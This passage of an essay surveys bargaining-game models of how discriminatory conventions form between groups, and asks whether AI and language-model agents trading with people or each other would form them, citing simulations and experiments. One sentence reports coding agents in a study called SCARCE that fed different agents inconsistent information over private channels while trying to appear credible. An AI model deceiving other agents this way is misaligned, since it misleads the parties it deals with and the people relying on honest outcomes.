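*Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor, 2016) models bargaining in academic research, where a failed project may ruin a graduate student's career but hardly affects a professor's. In its simulations, the group with the higher disagreement point (the payoff it gets if bargaining fails) more often got the large share. The stronger group also won most of Popa-Wyatt and colleagues' runs with accurate tags.

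Power also affects which convention lasts. LaCroix and O'Connor cite a proof by Peyton Young, one of the original model's creators, that when two populations bargain with each other, the only stochastically stable division is the one Nash proposed. When the groups differ in power, equal sharing therefore loses the long-run advantage it has between identical groups, at least if the players can choose from finely spaced demands.

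People seem to use this kind of power less than the theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects earned their disagreement payoffs before bargaining and responded to their bargaining position less than predicted.

It isn't obvious whether people or AI agents have the better fallback. A person may lose an afternoon to a failed negotiation, whereas software can start another with almost no time or expense. But an agent acts for a user, and a traveller who needs a room tonight has a poor fallback however long the software can keep negotiating. If a developer penalises an agent in training for every failed deal, the agent will also bargain as though its disagreement point were below zero.

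### How a few strong members help their whole group

Fallbacks vary among people and among AI agents. LaCroix and O'Connor therefore gave a high fallback, or disagreement point, to only a few members of one group. Their agents chose best replies, as in the original model, but made no random errors and started with empty memories. In the smallest version, each group had five members, and agents bargained over a pie of 10. When a deal failed, one agent got up to 4.5 and the other nine got nothing.

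The better that one agent's fallback was, the more often its whole group ended up demanding 6 while the other group accepted 4. A single powerful agent had less effect in larger populations, but four powerful agents in a population of 40 had a stronger effect than one in a population of 10.

This happens because agents learn about tags, not individuals. Members of the other group meet the powerful agent, find that it holds out for more, and associate its demands with its tag. They then ask for less from everyone with that tag.

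LaCroix and O'Connor also let agents keep a separate memory of each partner. The weaker members of the powerful agents' group still benefited, because agents who met a stranger relied on what they knew about the stranger's group. Permanent partnerships reduced this benefit. When agents had fixed partners from the start, only the powerful ones did better. When agents met at random for 100 rounds before their partners were fixed, and the powerful agents could fall back on 4.5, 90 percent of the powerful agents ended up demanding 6. So did 31 percent of the weaker agents in their group, about twice the share LaCroix and O'Connor would expect if nobody had extra power.

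Having powerful members who are seen more often can have the same effect as having more of them. When each group had four powerful agents but one group's four appeared in twice as many meetings, that group gained the advantage.

If the tag is "AI", agents for a few large buyers that can choose among several suppliers could win better terms for all AI agents, including those whose users have no alternative. Conversely, an agent with an excellent fallback may keep meeting counterparts that demand 70 because of what they have learned about its group.

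### The cultural Red King effect

In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor describes two other forms of power that she and Bruner tested. One is an outside option, such as working alone instead of collaborating. The other is a background payoff, which is income that doesn't depend on the bargain. Each helped the group that had more of it.

A background payoff can't affect an agent that uses best reply, because adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the best demand unchanged. Under the replicator dynamics, however, it makes a group learn more slowly, which can help the group get the larger share in bargaining. If one demand earns 4 while the group averages 2, the fraction of the group making that demand doubles in one step. If everyone also receives 10 from elsewhere, the demand earns 14 against an average of 12, and the fraction grows by only a sixth.

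When two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly sometimes gets the better terms, which biologists call the Red King effect. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2017) later showed that a difference in group size can produce a cultural version of this effect. Suppose 90 dark agents and 10 light ones meet at random, and each can demand 4, 5 or 6 out of a pie of 10.

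1. About 91 percent of a light agent's partners are dark, but only about 10 percent of a dark agent's partners are light. Light agents therefore gain experience of the other group nine times as fast.
2. Demands are mixed at first. Against an even mix, demanding 4 yields 4, demanding 5 yields 3.3 on average, and demanding 6 yields 2. Light agents soon learn to play safe and demand 4.
3. Dark agents have had few meetings with light agents by then, so their demands have changed little.
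4. As dark agents gain experience, they mostly meet light agents that demand 4. Their best reply is 6, and once they adopt it, light agents have no reason to ask for more.

When Bruner's two groups were the same size, they settled on equal shares in nearly 60 percent of runs, and each group got the larger share in about 20 percent. When the minority made up 1 percent of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62 percent of runs and the larger share in fewer than 7 percent.

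Bruner used the replicator dynamics. He found no such effect under a best-reply rule in which the same fraction of each group revises its demands every round, because both groups then adapt at the same speed. But O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found it among agents that make best replies to their own memories, as in the original model, because they learn only from games they have played. So the advantage comes from the difference in learning speed, and group size matters only when it creates that difference.

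A minority can't avoid the effect by dealing more with its own members. If it makes up 20 percent of the population, 80 percent of its meetings are with the majority, while 20 percent of the majority's meetings are with the minority. In Bruner's example, a preference for one's own group reduces these figures to 64 and 16 percent. The minority still learns four times as fast as the majority, so the unequal convention is just as likely to form, though it applies to fewer of the minority's deals.

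### When the effect weakens or reverses

Fast learners lose out only if they learn early to ask for little, and that depends on the sizes of the demands. The table gives each demand's average payoff against an even mix of all three, along with the group that benefited in O'Connor's simulations.

| Possible demands | Payoff from low | Payoff from middle | Payoff from high | Group that benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
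| 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | larger |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | larger |
| 2, 5, 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | smaller |
| 1, 5, 9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | smaller |

The low demand does better than the high one when it is worth more than a quarter of the pie. Below that, it yields so little that fast learners are more likely to start with high demands, and the slow group learns to accept less. Biologists call an advantage for the faster side a Red Queen effect. This effect was weaker in O'Connor's simulations because the two groups usually settled on equal shares when the low demand was so small.

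The original game corresponds to the second row, where the middle demand does best and the Red King effect is fairly weak. With a majority of 90 percent, the larger group got the large share in about 20 percent of runs. O'Connor then made agents suspicious of strangers by having some of them demand 7 the first time they met the other group. As she made this opening demand more likely, the larger group got the large share more often, rising to about 85 percent of runs. A minority learns to give way when it meets these aggressive demands early and often, before the majority has met much resistance.

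Existing discrimination and risk aversion also had a similar effect. Risk-averse agents prefer a sure small gain to a gamble on a larger one. In the game with demands of 2, 5 and 8, they rank the low demand above the high one, and the advantage moves from the smaller group back to the larger.

The faster side can also gain when there is no safe demand. Bruner simulated two groups that wanted to meet but preferred different places. If they went to different places, both got nothing. A minority making up 5 percent of the population got its preferred place in over 64 percent of runs. Two companies' agents face a similar choice when they must agree on a common data format. But in games where one side must back down, *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) found that majorities have the advantage when conflict is severe.

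### A test with human subjects

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 sessions. In each session, a computer assigned six people to one group and two to the other for 100 rounds. Each round, it paired both minority members with majority members, so minority members played every round and majority members played about 33 each. Players could demand 4 or 6 from a pie of 10. The researchers left out the equal split because people in laboratories choose it so readily. They didn't tell players that there were groups, so that the groups could differ only in experience. Each player received $7 plus the average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly chosen rounds.

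In the first 20 rounds, the two groups demanded 4 almost equally often. In the last 20, minority players demanded 4 69 percent of the time and majority players 50 percent. The gap widened during play, as the theory predicts, and the probability that a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance was 0.04.

Mohseni and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". The experiment had only a 58 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, and a test for a gap in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.08. Sessions varied widely. The minority made more low demands in nine of the 14, and chance alone would produce nine or more about one time in five. Majority players often kept demanding 4 when 6 would have paid more, perhaps out of fairness or caution. Because nobody could demand half, the experiment can't show how often a minority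 would end up worse off in the full Nash demand game.

### Which side learns faster when people deal with AI agents

Suppose people sell used furniture to AI buying agents that share one memory. Each sale creates a gain of 10 to divide, and either side can demand 4, 5 or 6. Sellers are at first evenly split among the three demands. After 300 sales, the shared memory holds about 100 of each demand, so the agents do best by demanding 4. A typical seller has made only one or two sales and has learned almost nothing. When sellers come back, they find agents that demand 4, and those who try demanding 6 get it. Although the agents learn faster, the resulting convention favours people. If the possible demands were 2, 5 and 8, the agents would learn to demand 5, and equal sharing would be more likely.

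Now suppose the agents have fixed weights, keep no memory of past sales and are updated once a year. They come from several companies, and their demands start out evenly mixed. The sellers now learn faster than the agents, and after a dozen or so sales each, most of them ask for 4. When the companies retrain their agents on the year's sales, demanding 6 has the best record, so the new versions demand 6 and the resulting convention favours the AI agents.

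However, a company can choose its agents' initial demands, so the starting mix need not be random. Updating slowly helps a group only if it starts with favorable demands. If all the fixed agents ask for 5, sellers learn to ask for 5 too, and the companies have no reason to change that demand at the yearly update. If the companies make their agents ask for 4 to close more deals, sellers learn to ask for 6.

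Outnumbering people can also favour AI agents, provided each agent learns separately. If 90 agents and 10 people have 900 meetings with each other, each person has met AI agents 90 times, while each agent has met people only 10 times, so the people adapt sooner. But if the agents pool their experience, they can learn from all 900 meetings, and the people then adapt more slowly than the agents.

A large shared memory may still help once a convention has formed. O'Connor discusses a proof by Young that the group with the shorter memory gets the worse terms in the very long run, because a few unusual demands can change its behaviour. Edoardo Gallo reached a similar result for groups whose members have fewer connections to learn from, and such groups did worse on average in his experiment. A memory that fills quickly and holds thousands of deals could hurt AI agents while a convention is forming,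 but make a favourable convention harder to change afterwards.

### Conventions and prices that reflect real differences

AI agents may get worse terms than people because they are riskier customers, rather than because of a discriminatory convention. Suppose each cancelled order costs a seller $20, and AI buyers cancel 10 percent of their orders while people cancel 2 percent. Cancellations then cost the seller an average of $2 per AI order and 40 cents per human order, so charging AI buyers $1.60 more per order covers the extra risk. If the seller charges them $8 more, the extra risk accounts for only a fifth of the gap.

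Skill can also produce a gap, as it did in Anthropic's market, where the stronger model negotiated better prices. Power is harder to classify. If a seller charges AI buyers more because their users have nowhere else to shop, the gap depends on who has the better fallback, so it isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't reflect the seller's costs or the buyers' skill either.

The most useful test is to give the seller a verified record of the buyer's past cancellations and then change only the buyer's tag. If the price changes, it depends on something other than the recorded risk. Without the record, the seller may use the tag to estimate risk. O'Connor mentions experiments in which researchers sent employers job applications that were identical except for the names, and those with white and male names were more likely to bring offers and higher starting salaries. The experiments alone can't rule out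 that employers used the names to guess at something the applications left out.

A gap that remains after this test could still be a bias from training. An experimenter can clear an AI seller's stored memory and repeat the test. If the gap disappears, the seller learned it from past deals. If it remains, it comes from the seller's instructions or weights, although retraining on past deals could also have put a convention in the weights.

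Comparing several markets would provide stronger evidence. A difference in risk should favour the same side wherever it exists, while an arbitrary convention can favour different sides in markets that started out alike, as it did in the Sydney sessions with coloured cards. Observing a market as the risk changes would also help. If AI buyers start cancelling only 2 percent of their orders, sellers should drop a surcharge based on risk once they notice, but a surcharge based on convention can continue.

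Better information may reduce discrimination as well as reveal it. Onuchic and Ray (2021), in *Signaling and Discrimination in Collaborative Projects*, modelled people who work in pairs and found that revealing in some cases which partner contributed more can reduce the scope for discrimination based on identities that have no effect on the work. A marketplace could try something similar by showing each agent's verified record of completed deals next to its offers.

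## How language-model agents learn from past dealings

A verified record protects a disadvantaged agent only if its counterparts base their demands on that record and not on the tag. Agents in the bargaining model follow a fixed rule, in which they tally the past demands they remember and make whichever demand would have earned the highest payoff against them. A language model receives its record as text, and no fixed rule determines how that text, its instructions and any habits from training produce a demand.

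A language-model agent with a record of past dealings might predict what its next counterpart will ask for and respond to that, much as the simulated agents do. It might copy what other agents of its own kind did, or plan several deals ahead. It might also ignore the record and follow a habit from training, such as asking for half. The table shows what an agent would do under three of these rules after four different histories of meetings between agents of two colours.

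| Other colour has demanded | Own colour has demanded | Best reply | Copying own colour | Always asking for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The top two rows show a discriminatory convention from each side. Best reply and copying lead to the same demand there, so either rule would keep the convention going. They lead to different demands in the bottom two rows, where no convention has formed yet. An agent making the best reply looks for a demand that fits the other side's, while a copier repeats the failed demand of 70 or the wasteful demand of 30.

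Pure copiers could reach a discriminatory convention only by chance. If each colour settled on 30, 50 or 70 independently and with equal probability, a demand of 70 would meet a demand of 30 in two cases out of nine, and the demands would be incompatible in three. Whether language-model agents are likely to form classes therefore depends on how much they attend to payoffs as well as to what others do.

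### Conventions among copies of one model

The best evidence that language models can build conventions from memory comes from the naming game, in which two agents score only if they pick the same letter. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of the same model, which were paired at random and chose from ten letters. Both players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see both players' choices and its own gains or losses from its last five games. The prompt did not mention any agents other than the current partner.

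The team tested three versions of Meta's Llama model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every group came to use a single letter, and all but those running the oldest Llama model did so by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, the team traced how Llama 3.1 used its memory. An agent whose first game succeeded kept its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and one whose first game failed switched 97.3 percent of the time. After two games in which its partners had chosen each letter once, the agent favored the more recent letter in three of the four such histories.

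In the naming game, best reply and copying would both produce this behaviour, because the best reply to a letter is the same letter. The Nash demand game would distinguish the two rules, because the best reply to a demand of 70 is a demand of 30, not another 70. The naming game's inability to distinguish them also limits what the network experiments of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert can show about bargaining.

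The groups developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. With an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose the letter M 50.8 percent of the time, too close to half to count as a bias. By its third game, it chose M about 56 percent of the time, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout that history, the agent chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Each extra M made a successful match on M more likely, and that success led more agents to choose M.

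Flint Ashery's team also tested how many determined agents it takes to overturn a letter the group has settled on. They gave every agent a memory containing only that letter, then added agents that always chose the other one. The share needed ranged from 2 percent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any determined agents.

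In the bargaining model, dark agents stop demanding 70 once more than about 29 percent of light agents demand half. The naming results suggest that no single percentage would hold for language models.

### Larger groups and predictable outcomes

In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five games. They used 11 pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his". They then simulated agents that followed the measured probabilities, which let them study groups far too large to run with the models.

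Chance mattered less as groups grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time. The figure rose to 72 percent for groups of ten, 98 percent for groups of 100 and practically 100 percent for groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

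Playing together could strengthen an agent's initial preference, create one where none existed, or reverse it. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the four models and on "his" with the other two, although individual agents started with almost the same preferences in all four.

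Tags in the bargaining model are arbitrary in the sense that each colour is equally likely to end up with the advantage. If Flint and colleagues' results extend to bargaining, a large market of copies of one model might favour the same tag every time, because the model reacts to the tag's name in a way that no test of a single agent would reveal. Comparing markets would then be a weaker test for a discriminatory convention than it is among people, since an arbitrary convention could favour the same side everywhere. Swapping the tags' names would be more informative. However, the words in Flint and colleagues' simulations all earned the same payoff, so it isn't clear from the simulations whether such a preference would survive when one side has to accept less.

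### Copies that have no history

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed memory and had two copies of the same model play a game once, without communicating. They told each copy that its counterpart was the same model. They tested 13 models on seven kinds of two-player game. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, and 0 meant the result of the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy.

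The two most capable models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other 11 models, which anyone can download, generally did better when both players had to choose the same action, because two copies that reason alike tend to do so. That tendency hurt them when the players had to choose different actions, and several models scored below −0.5. Sinishaw and colleagues point out that the copies had no signal, such as a player number, to decide who should do what.

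A tag could provide that signal, but only once it has acquired a meaning. Two copies seeing the tags "dark" and "light" for the first time can tell the tags apart, but neither has a reason to think that dark should get more. They also don't need to behave differently in the Nash demand game, because both can ask for half. Copies without a history would therefore probably start close to equal sharing, and any inequality would have to come from later dealings or from the tag's name.

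### The effect of a tag and the effect of a history

Chen came closer to the tagged bargaining model by giving agents arbitrary group names and a shared past. In the basic experiment, Chen split eight copies of a model into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. The names were reassigned for each new society of eight, so they carried no information. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. By the end, each agent had a log of about 30 events, which recorded who gave how much to whom and which groups they belonged to.

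Each agent then made separate decisions about how to divide points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The decisions came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent could see the log or the group names. Chen measured favoritism as the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other group. The experiments covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, in about 4,400 societies.

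In earlier studies of this kind, the agent had to give all the points away, so it lost nothing by favoring its own group. Chen ran that version and another in which the agent could keep points for itself. The results differed greatly between the two versions, for example with GPT-4.1 mini.

| GPT-4.1 mini | Favoritism from the tag alone | Favoritism added by the history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must give all ten points away | 6.23 | 0.42 |
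| Agent may keep points | 1.84 | 3.77 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models reacted strongly to a tag alone when giving points away took nothing from their own total. Once they could keep points for themselves, the typical effect of the tag fell from about 6 points to about 2. The history then mattered more, increasing favoritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, by roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. The version in which models could keep points is the better guide to bargaining, where every concession leaves the agent with less.

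Agents also applied what they had learned to strangers, as the bargaining model requires. GPT-4.1 mini's history added 3.49 points of favoritism between two newcomers when the agent knew only their groups. Some language models did this after very little experience. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a history effect of 7.4 points after two rounds, while GPT-4.1's effect was still growing after ten.

To find out what the agents were learning, Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones. In the first script, each group favored itself; in the second, everyone split evenly; and in the third, the agent's own group favored the other group. The fourth kept the pattern of each group favoring itself but made the candidate from the agent's own group personally stingy and the outsider generous. The table shows the resulting favoritism. Negative numbers mean the agent gave the outsider more.

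| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and have no fixed loyalty to it. All 18 models gave more to outsiders after watching their own group do so. When an individual's record conflicted with the group pattern, the 11 stronger OpenAI models followed the individual's record and the four smallest followed the group pattern. These tests hid the group tags at the moment of decision. When Chen showed the tags, GPT-4.1 went from favoring the generous outsider by 1.6 points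 to favoring the stingy insider by half a point.

Testing an agent without a biased history can be misleading, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show. In societies that formed naturally, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. After the script in which each group favored itself, it favored its own group by 5.61 points. It began every natural game with an even split, so its copies saw only even splits and kept making them. When Chen showed it only its own part of the biased history, it favored its group by 0.23 points, compared with 4.96 when it saw only what others had done. A market of Astra agents might therefore stay equal indefinitely, but a single Astra agent entering a market with an established bias could adopt that bias.

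Claude Opus 5.5 moderately copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied its group's favoritism. Sonnet 5.5, made by the same company, copied both.

Hiding the tags did not remove favoritism if agents could recognise one another by name. When Chen hid the tags and also gave the candidates new names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. A platform that hides tags but gives agents lasting pseudonyms would thus stop agents from discriminating against strangers, but not against those whose group they already know.

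The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 points to −0.10. Chen claims that the effect appears under every wording tested, but makes this claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models. The Claude results come from a smaller set of tests.

### Why favoritism is not submission

Each of Chen's agents divided points alone, so no division could fail. The agents therefore could not learn from failed deals to ask for less, as light agents do in the Nash demand game. Every agent in both groups could give ten points to its own side in every round without making anyone else yield.

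The script in which an agent's own group favors outsiders comes closest to submission. It shows that most models can learn by copying to give more to the other group, as light agents would have to. The script in which each group favors itself shows that most models can also learn the dark agents' part. Chen did not test the combination, in which both groups favor the same group. The results are evidence that language models could maintain an unequal pattern. But because Chen wrote the histories, they can't show how a group would come to treat itself worse, and they provide little evidence about whether it would.

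A further experiment suggests that language-model agents may resist the submissive role. Chen formed three groups of four agents, gave the groups very different starting wealth, and displayed each agent's wealth beside its name. Agents in the poor group favoured their own side more than agents in the rich group did. With GPT-4.1, the bias was 5.5 points in the poor group and 1.2 in the rich group. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the poor group gained more wealth over ten rounds than the rich group. The difference between rich and poor agents' behaviour disappeared when Chen hid the wealth figures. In a discriminatory convention, a light agent sees only its own deals, so it might not know that its group is falling behind.

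### Planning ahead

Myopic agents never accept a loss now to change what a partner does later, but language models sometimes look ahead. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The prompt told the models they would play ten rounds with the same partner. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine and in none at round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round.

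Many models also responded to what their partner had just done. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after its partner defected. Others, such as GPT-5 Nano, defected almost regardless of their partner's last move.

Agents can show similar foresight in more realistic tasks. The coding agents in *SCARCE* considered how other agents would later interpret their decisions and tried to appear credible. They also used private channels to give different agents inconsistent information, which no agent in the bargaining model could do.

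Foresight changes the prediction only when partners are likely to meet again and can recognise each other. Suppose a dark agent makes best replies to its last 20 deals with one light agent, which asked for 30 in all of them. If the light agent starts insisting on 50, it loses 30 points in each of the next six deals, after which the dark agent also switches to 50. The light agent then gains 20 points per deal compared with before, so it needs nine more deals to recover the 180 points it lost. It comes out ahead by resisting if the two expect to meet more than 15 times. If the dark agent remembers only five deals, it switches after two failures, and the light agent comes out ahead after five meetings.

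In a large market of strangers, other light agents would get nearly all the benefit of one agent's resistance, so even an agent that plans well would have little reason to resist. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) is consistent with this. Its purpose-built agents, which learned to predict one opponent and planned ahead, reached agreement more often and earned more than agents using a simple rule of thumb. The game had only two players and no groups, so each could expect to benefit from what it taught the other.

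### Habits from training

Affonso's games included the Nash demand game, without group tags. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent of the pie on average. Two agents that both make demands in that range leave 18 to 36 percent of the pie unclaimed. Average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent across the models that Affonso had play each other. These models are now several generations old, and Affonso gave the more capable ones only one trial against each fixed opponent.

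A modest demand looks fair, but others can exploit it. If agents from one company usually ask for no more than 41 out of 100, a counterpart that learns from experience will find that it can take 59. The company's name would then predict which agents yield. If the modest agents later learned to expect high demands, their best reply would be to stay modest, and the difference could persist even without the habit that caused it.

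Other studies have found that language models tend to play fairly or cautiously. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of language models with people in strategic games and concludes that the models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) tested agents with human profiles in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. The average offer was 41 out of 100, and agents often rejected low offers.

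Agents that are willing to reject low offers make a discriminatory convention harder to sustain, because it lasts only if light agents accept 30. An agent that always chose the best reply would accept any positive amount. If most agents also start by asking for half, their partners remember demands of 50 and will then demand 50 themselves, whether they choose the best reply or copy. These fair habits make an unequal convention less likely to arise among current models that begin equally, though companies can change the habits with an update.

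### Whether the agents are learning or reciting

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the naming experiments show conventions forming at all. Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so a model might recognise the game and reproduce published results. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it reminded them of anything. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer predicted that the whole group would agree. Barrie and Törnberg add that the program made agreement easier by narrowing an agent's list of words to the last one that had matched.

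Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the best move for a pair doesn't explain agreement across a group. If every pair stuck to its first match, different pairs would keep different letters. When they asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. A memorised result also wouldn't explain why unbiased agents develop a group preference, or why a few determined agents can overturn a letter everybody agrees on.

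This reply is convincing for the naming game, where the literature gives no reason to prefer one letter, but less convincing for bargaining. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models said they had based their ultimatum game choices on existing research. The Nash demand game also has a well-known fair answer. A model that asks for half might be following the record of past dealings, a trained sense of fairness or a textbook, and we can't tell which from its demand alone.

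*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, makes a broader critique. A revised version from September 2026 reviews 576 simulations of societies of language models and scores them on six principles, including whether the agents interact, whether the prompt pushes them towards a result, and whether they can guess what the experiment is about. At least 91 percent of the simulations broke one of the principles. Six recent models correctly guessed the purpose of an experiment 65 percent of the time. In every study of bargaining over how to divide something that Zhou and colleagues could score, at least half of the six models guessed the experiment's purpose.

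They also repeated five published experiments with stricter designs. One of the originals had found that language models form balanced patterns of friends and enemies, as a well-known theory predicts. When the agents had to infer from conversation who was friendly, and the theory was harder to recognise, the share of balanced outcomes fell from 61 to 34 percent.

Zhou and colleagues criticise the use of language models to draw conclusions about human society. Some of their objections are weaker when the question is about AI agents themselves. A group of identical copies is a poor model of a human population but a realistic model of the agents that one company runs. A deployed model also keeps what it has learned from social science. However, a laboratory game is much easier to recognise than a negotiation over delivery dates. If recognising the game makes agents fairer, experiments will underestimate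 how often they form unequal conventions in real markets.

Chen's agents favored outsiders after watching their group do so, whereas an agent reciting what psychologists have found about groups would favor its own. That result is hard to explain unless the agents were responding at least partly to the particular history they saw. But agents may also take the history as a hint about what the experimenter expects, and the result doesn't rule this out. The agents in the naming game were told in their prompt that examining the history was important, so they attended to past games partly because of the instructions.

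### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have put language models or other neural-network learners into a Nash demand game with arbitrary tags. Weisbuch used tags, but his agents only kept scores for three demands. The learning algorithms that Kamp and Fish studied could reach unequal bargains, but only between two players without tags. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), identical agents gathered a shared resource. Where territory was easy to defend, the first agent to learn to exclude others held most of the rewards for a long time. The winner was determined by chance, as in the bargaining model, but the advantage went to one agent rather than a group.

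The missing experiment would be practical to run. Twenty-four copies of a model, half tagged dark and half light, could play 60 rounds with random partners, demanding 30, 50 or 70 each time. Each agent would see its own past deals, labelled with the partner's tag, and would meet agents of the other colour about 31 times. In the Sydney experiment, people needed about eight such meetings to settle on a convention. One run would take 1,440 decisions and 100 runs would take 144,000, less than a twentieth of the 3.3 million model calls in Chen's study.

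A run would count as discriminatory if, in the last 20 rounds, one colour demanded 70 and the other 30 in at least 80 percent of mixed meetings. The researchers would need to report how many of the 100 runs met this standard, which Axtell and colleagues did not do. If no run met it, the researchers could be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 percent for that model and prompt. They should also run the game with the tags hidden, and swap the tags' names in half of the runs to detect a preference for one of the names.

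The agents' starting memories would also need to vary. Empty memories would show the model's own habits, and evenly mixed ones would match the replication by Poza and colleagues. A third set could use the mixture from which the simulated population can move toward any outcome. Runs that start with an established discriminatory convention would separately test whether language models maintain it. The researchers could then repeat all these runs with models from two companies, using the company's name as the tag.

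Researchers could identify the rule that agents follow by giving them scripted histories. After a history in which both colours always demanded 70, a best-replying agent asks for 30, a copier asks for 70, and an agent with a habit of fairness asks for 50. A history of four low, three middle and three high demands would distinguish best reply from replying only to the most common demand. Telling some agents that they will meet the same partner 20 more times would show whether they resist when doing so could benefit them.

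To make the game harder to recognise, researchers could describe it as two delivery agents requesting minutes at a loading bay, with both losing their slot if their requests total more than an hour. They could then ask the model in a separate session what the task was about, and compare results from the versions it recognised with results from those it didn't.

They should also include a version without the middle demand, as Mohseni and colleagues did with people. No division would then be both fair and efficient in a single deal, so tags would be more useful for avoiding failure. If discriminatory conventions formed in that version but not in the full game, the agents would be able to use tags to avoid failure but would prefer an equal split when one is available. If no such conventions formed in either version, the bargaining model's account of how classes arise would probably not apply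 to those agents, even if they could still copy an unequal pattern established by someone else.

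## How long a convention lasts and what retraining does to it

An unequal convention does less harm if it soon collapses. In the bargaining model, only chance can end one, because every agent already makes the best reply to what it remembers. Axtell and colleagues proved that equal sharing prevails in the very long run, because ending a discriminatory convention takes fewer mistakes than ending equal sharing.

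### Counting the mistakes

Under a discriminatory convention, a dark agent stops demanding 70 once light agents' mistaken demands of 50 fill more than 2/7 of its memory, which means at least six entries out of 20. Changing a light agent's behavior would take more mistakes by dark agents, so the convention breaks down most easily through light agents' mistakes.

Under equal sharing, an agent remembers only demands of 50. If a share x of the demands in its memory are instead mistaken demands of 70, demanding 50 yields an expected 50(1 − x) and demanding 30 yields 30, so the agent switches to 30 once x exceeds 2/5. With a memory of 20 demands, eight mistakes leave it indifferent and nine make it switch.

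One dark agent's switch can spread without any further mistakes. Suppose the agent meets the same light agent 13 times before the six mistakes drop out of its memory. That light agent now remembers enough demands of 50 to ask for 50 itself, and it can lead other dark agents to switch. Such a run of meetings is extremely unlikely in a population of 100, but its probability does not depend on the error rate. As mistakes become rarer, the chance of an escape therefore depends mainly on how many mistakes it needs. If a particular mistake has a 1 in 30 chance, needing three more makes an escape 27,000 times less likely, and if the chance is 1 in 300, it makes an escape 27 million times less likely.

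The proof holds as the error rate approaches zero, and real error rates may be too high for it to apply. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* notes that stochastic stability also assumes a fixed number of players. It describes games in which players use a stochastically stable strategy arbitrarily rarely in the long run.

The count also treats all mistakes as equally likely. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, study agents that are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff they would lose by it. In the original game, we can then compare escape routes by multiplying the share of mistakes each one needs by the payoff lost per mistake.

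| Way out | Share of mistakes needed | Loss per mistake | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
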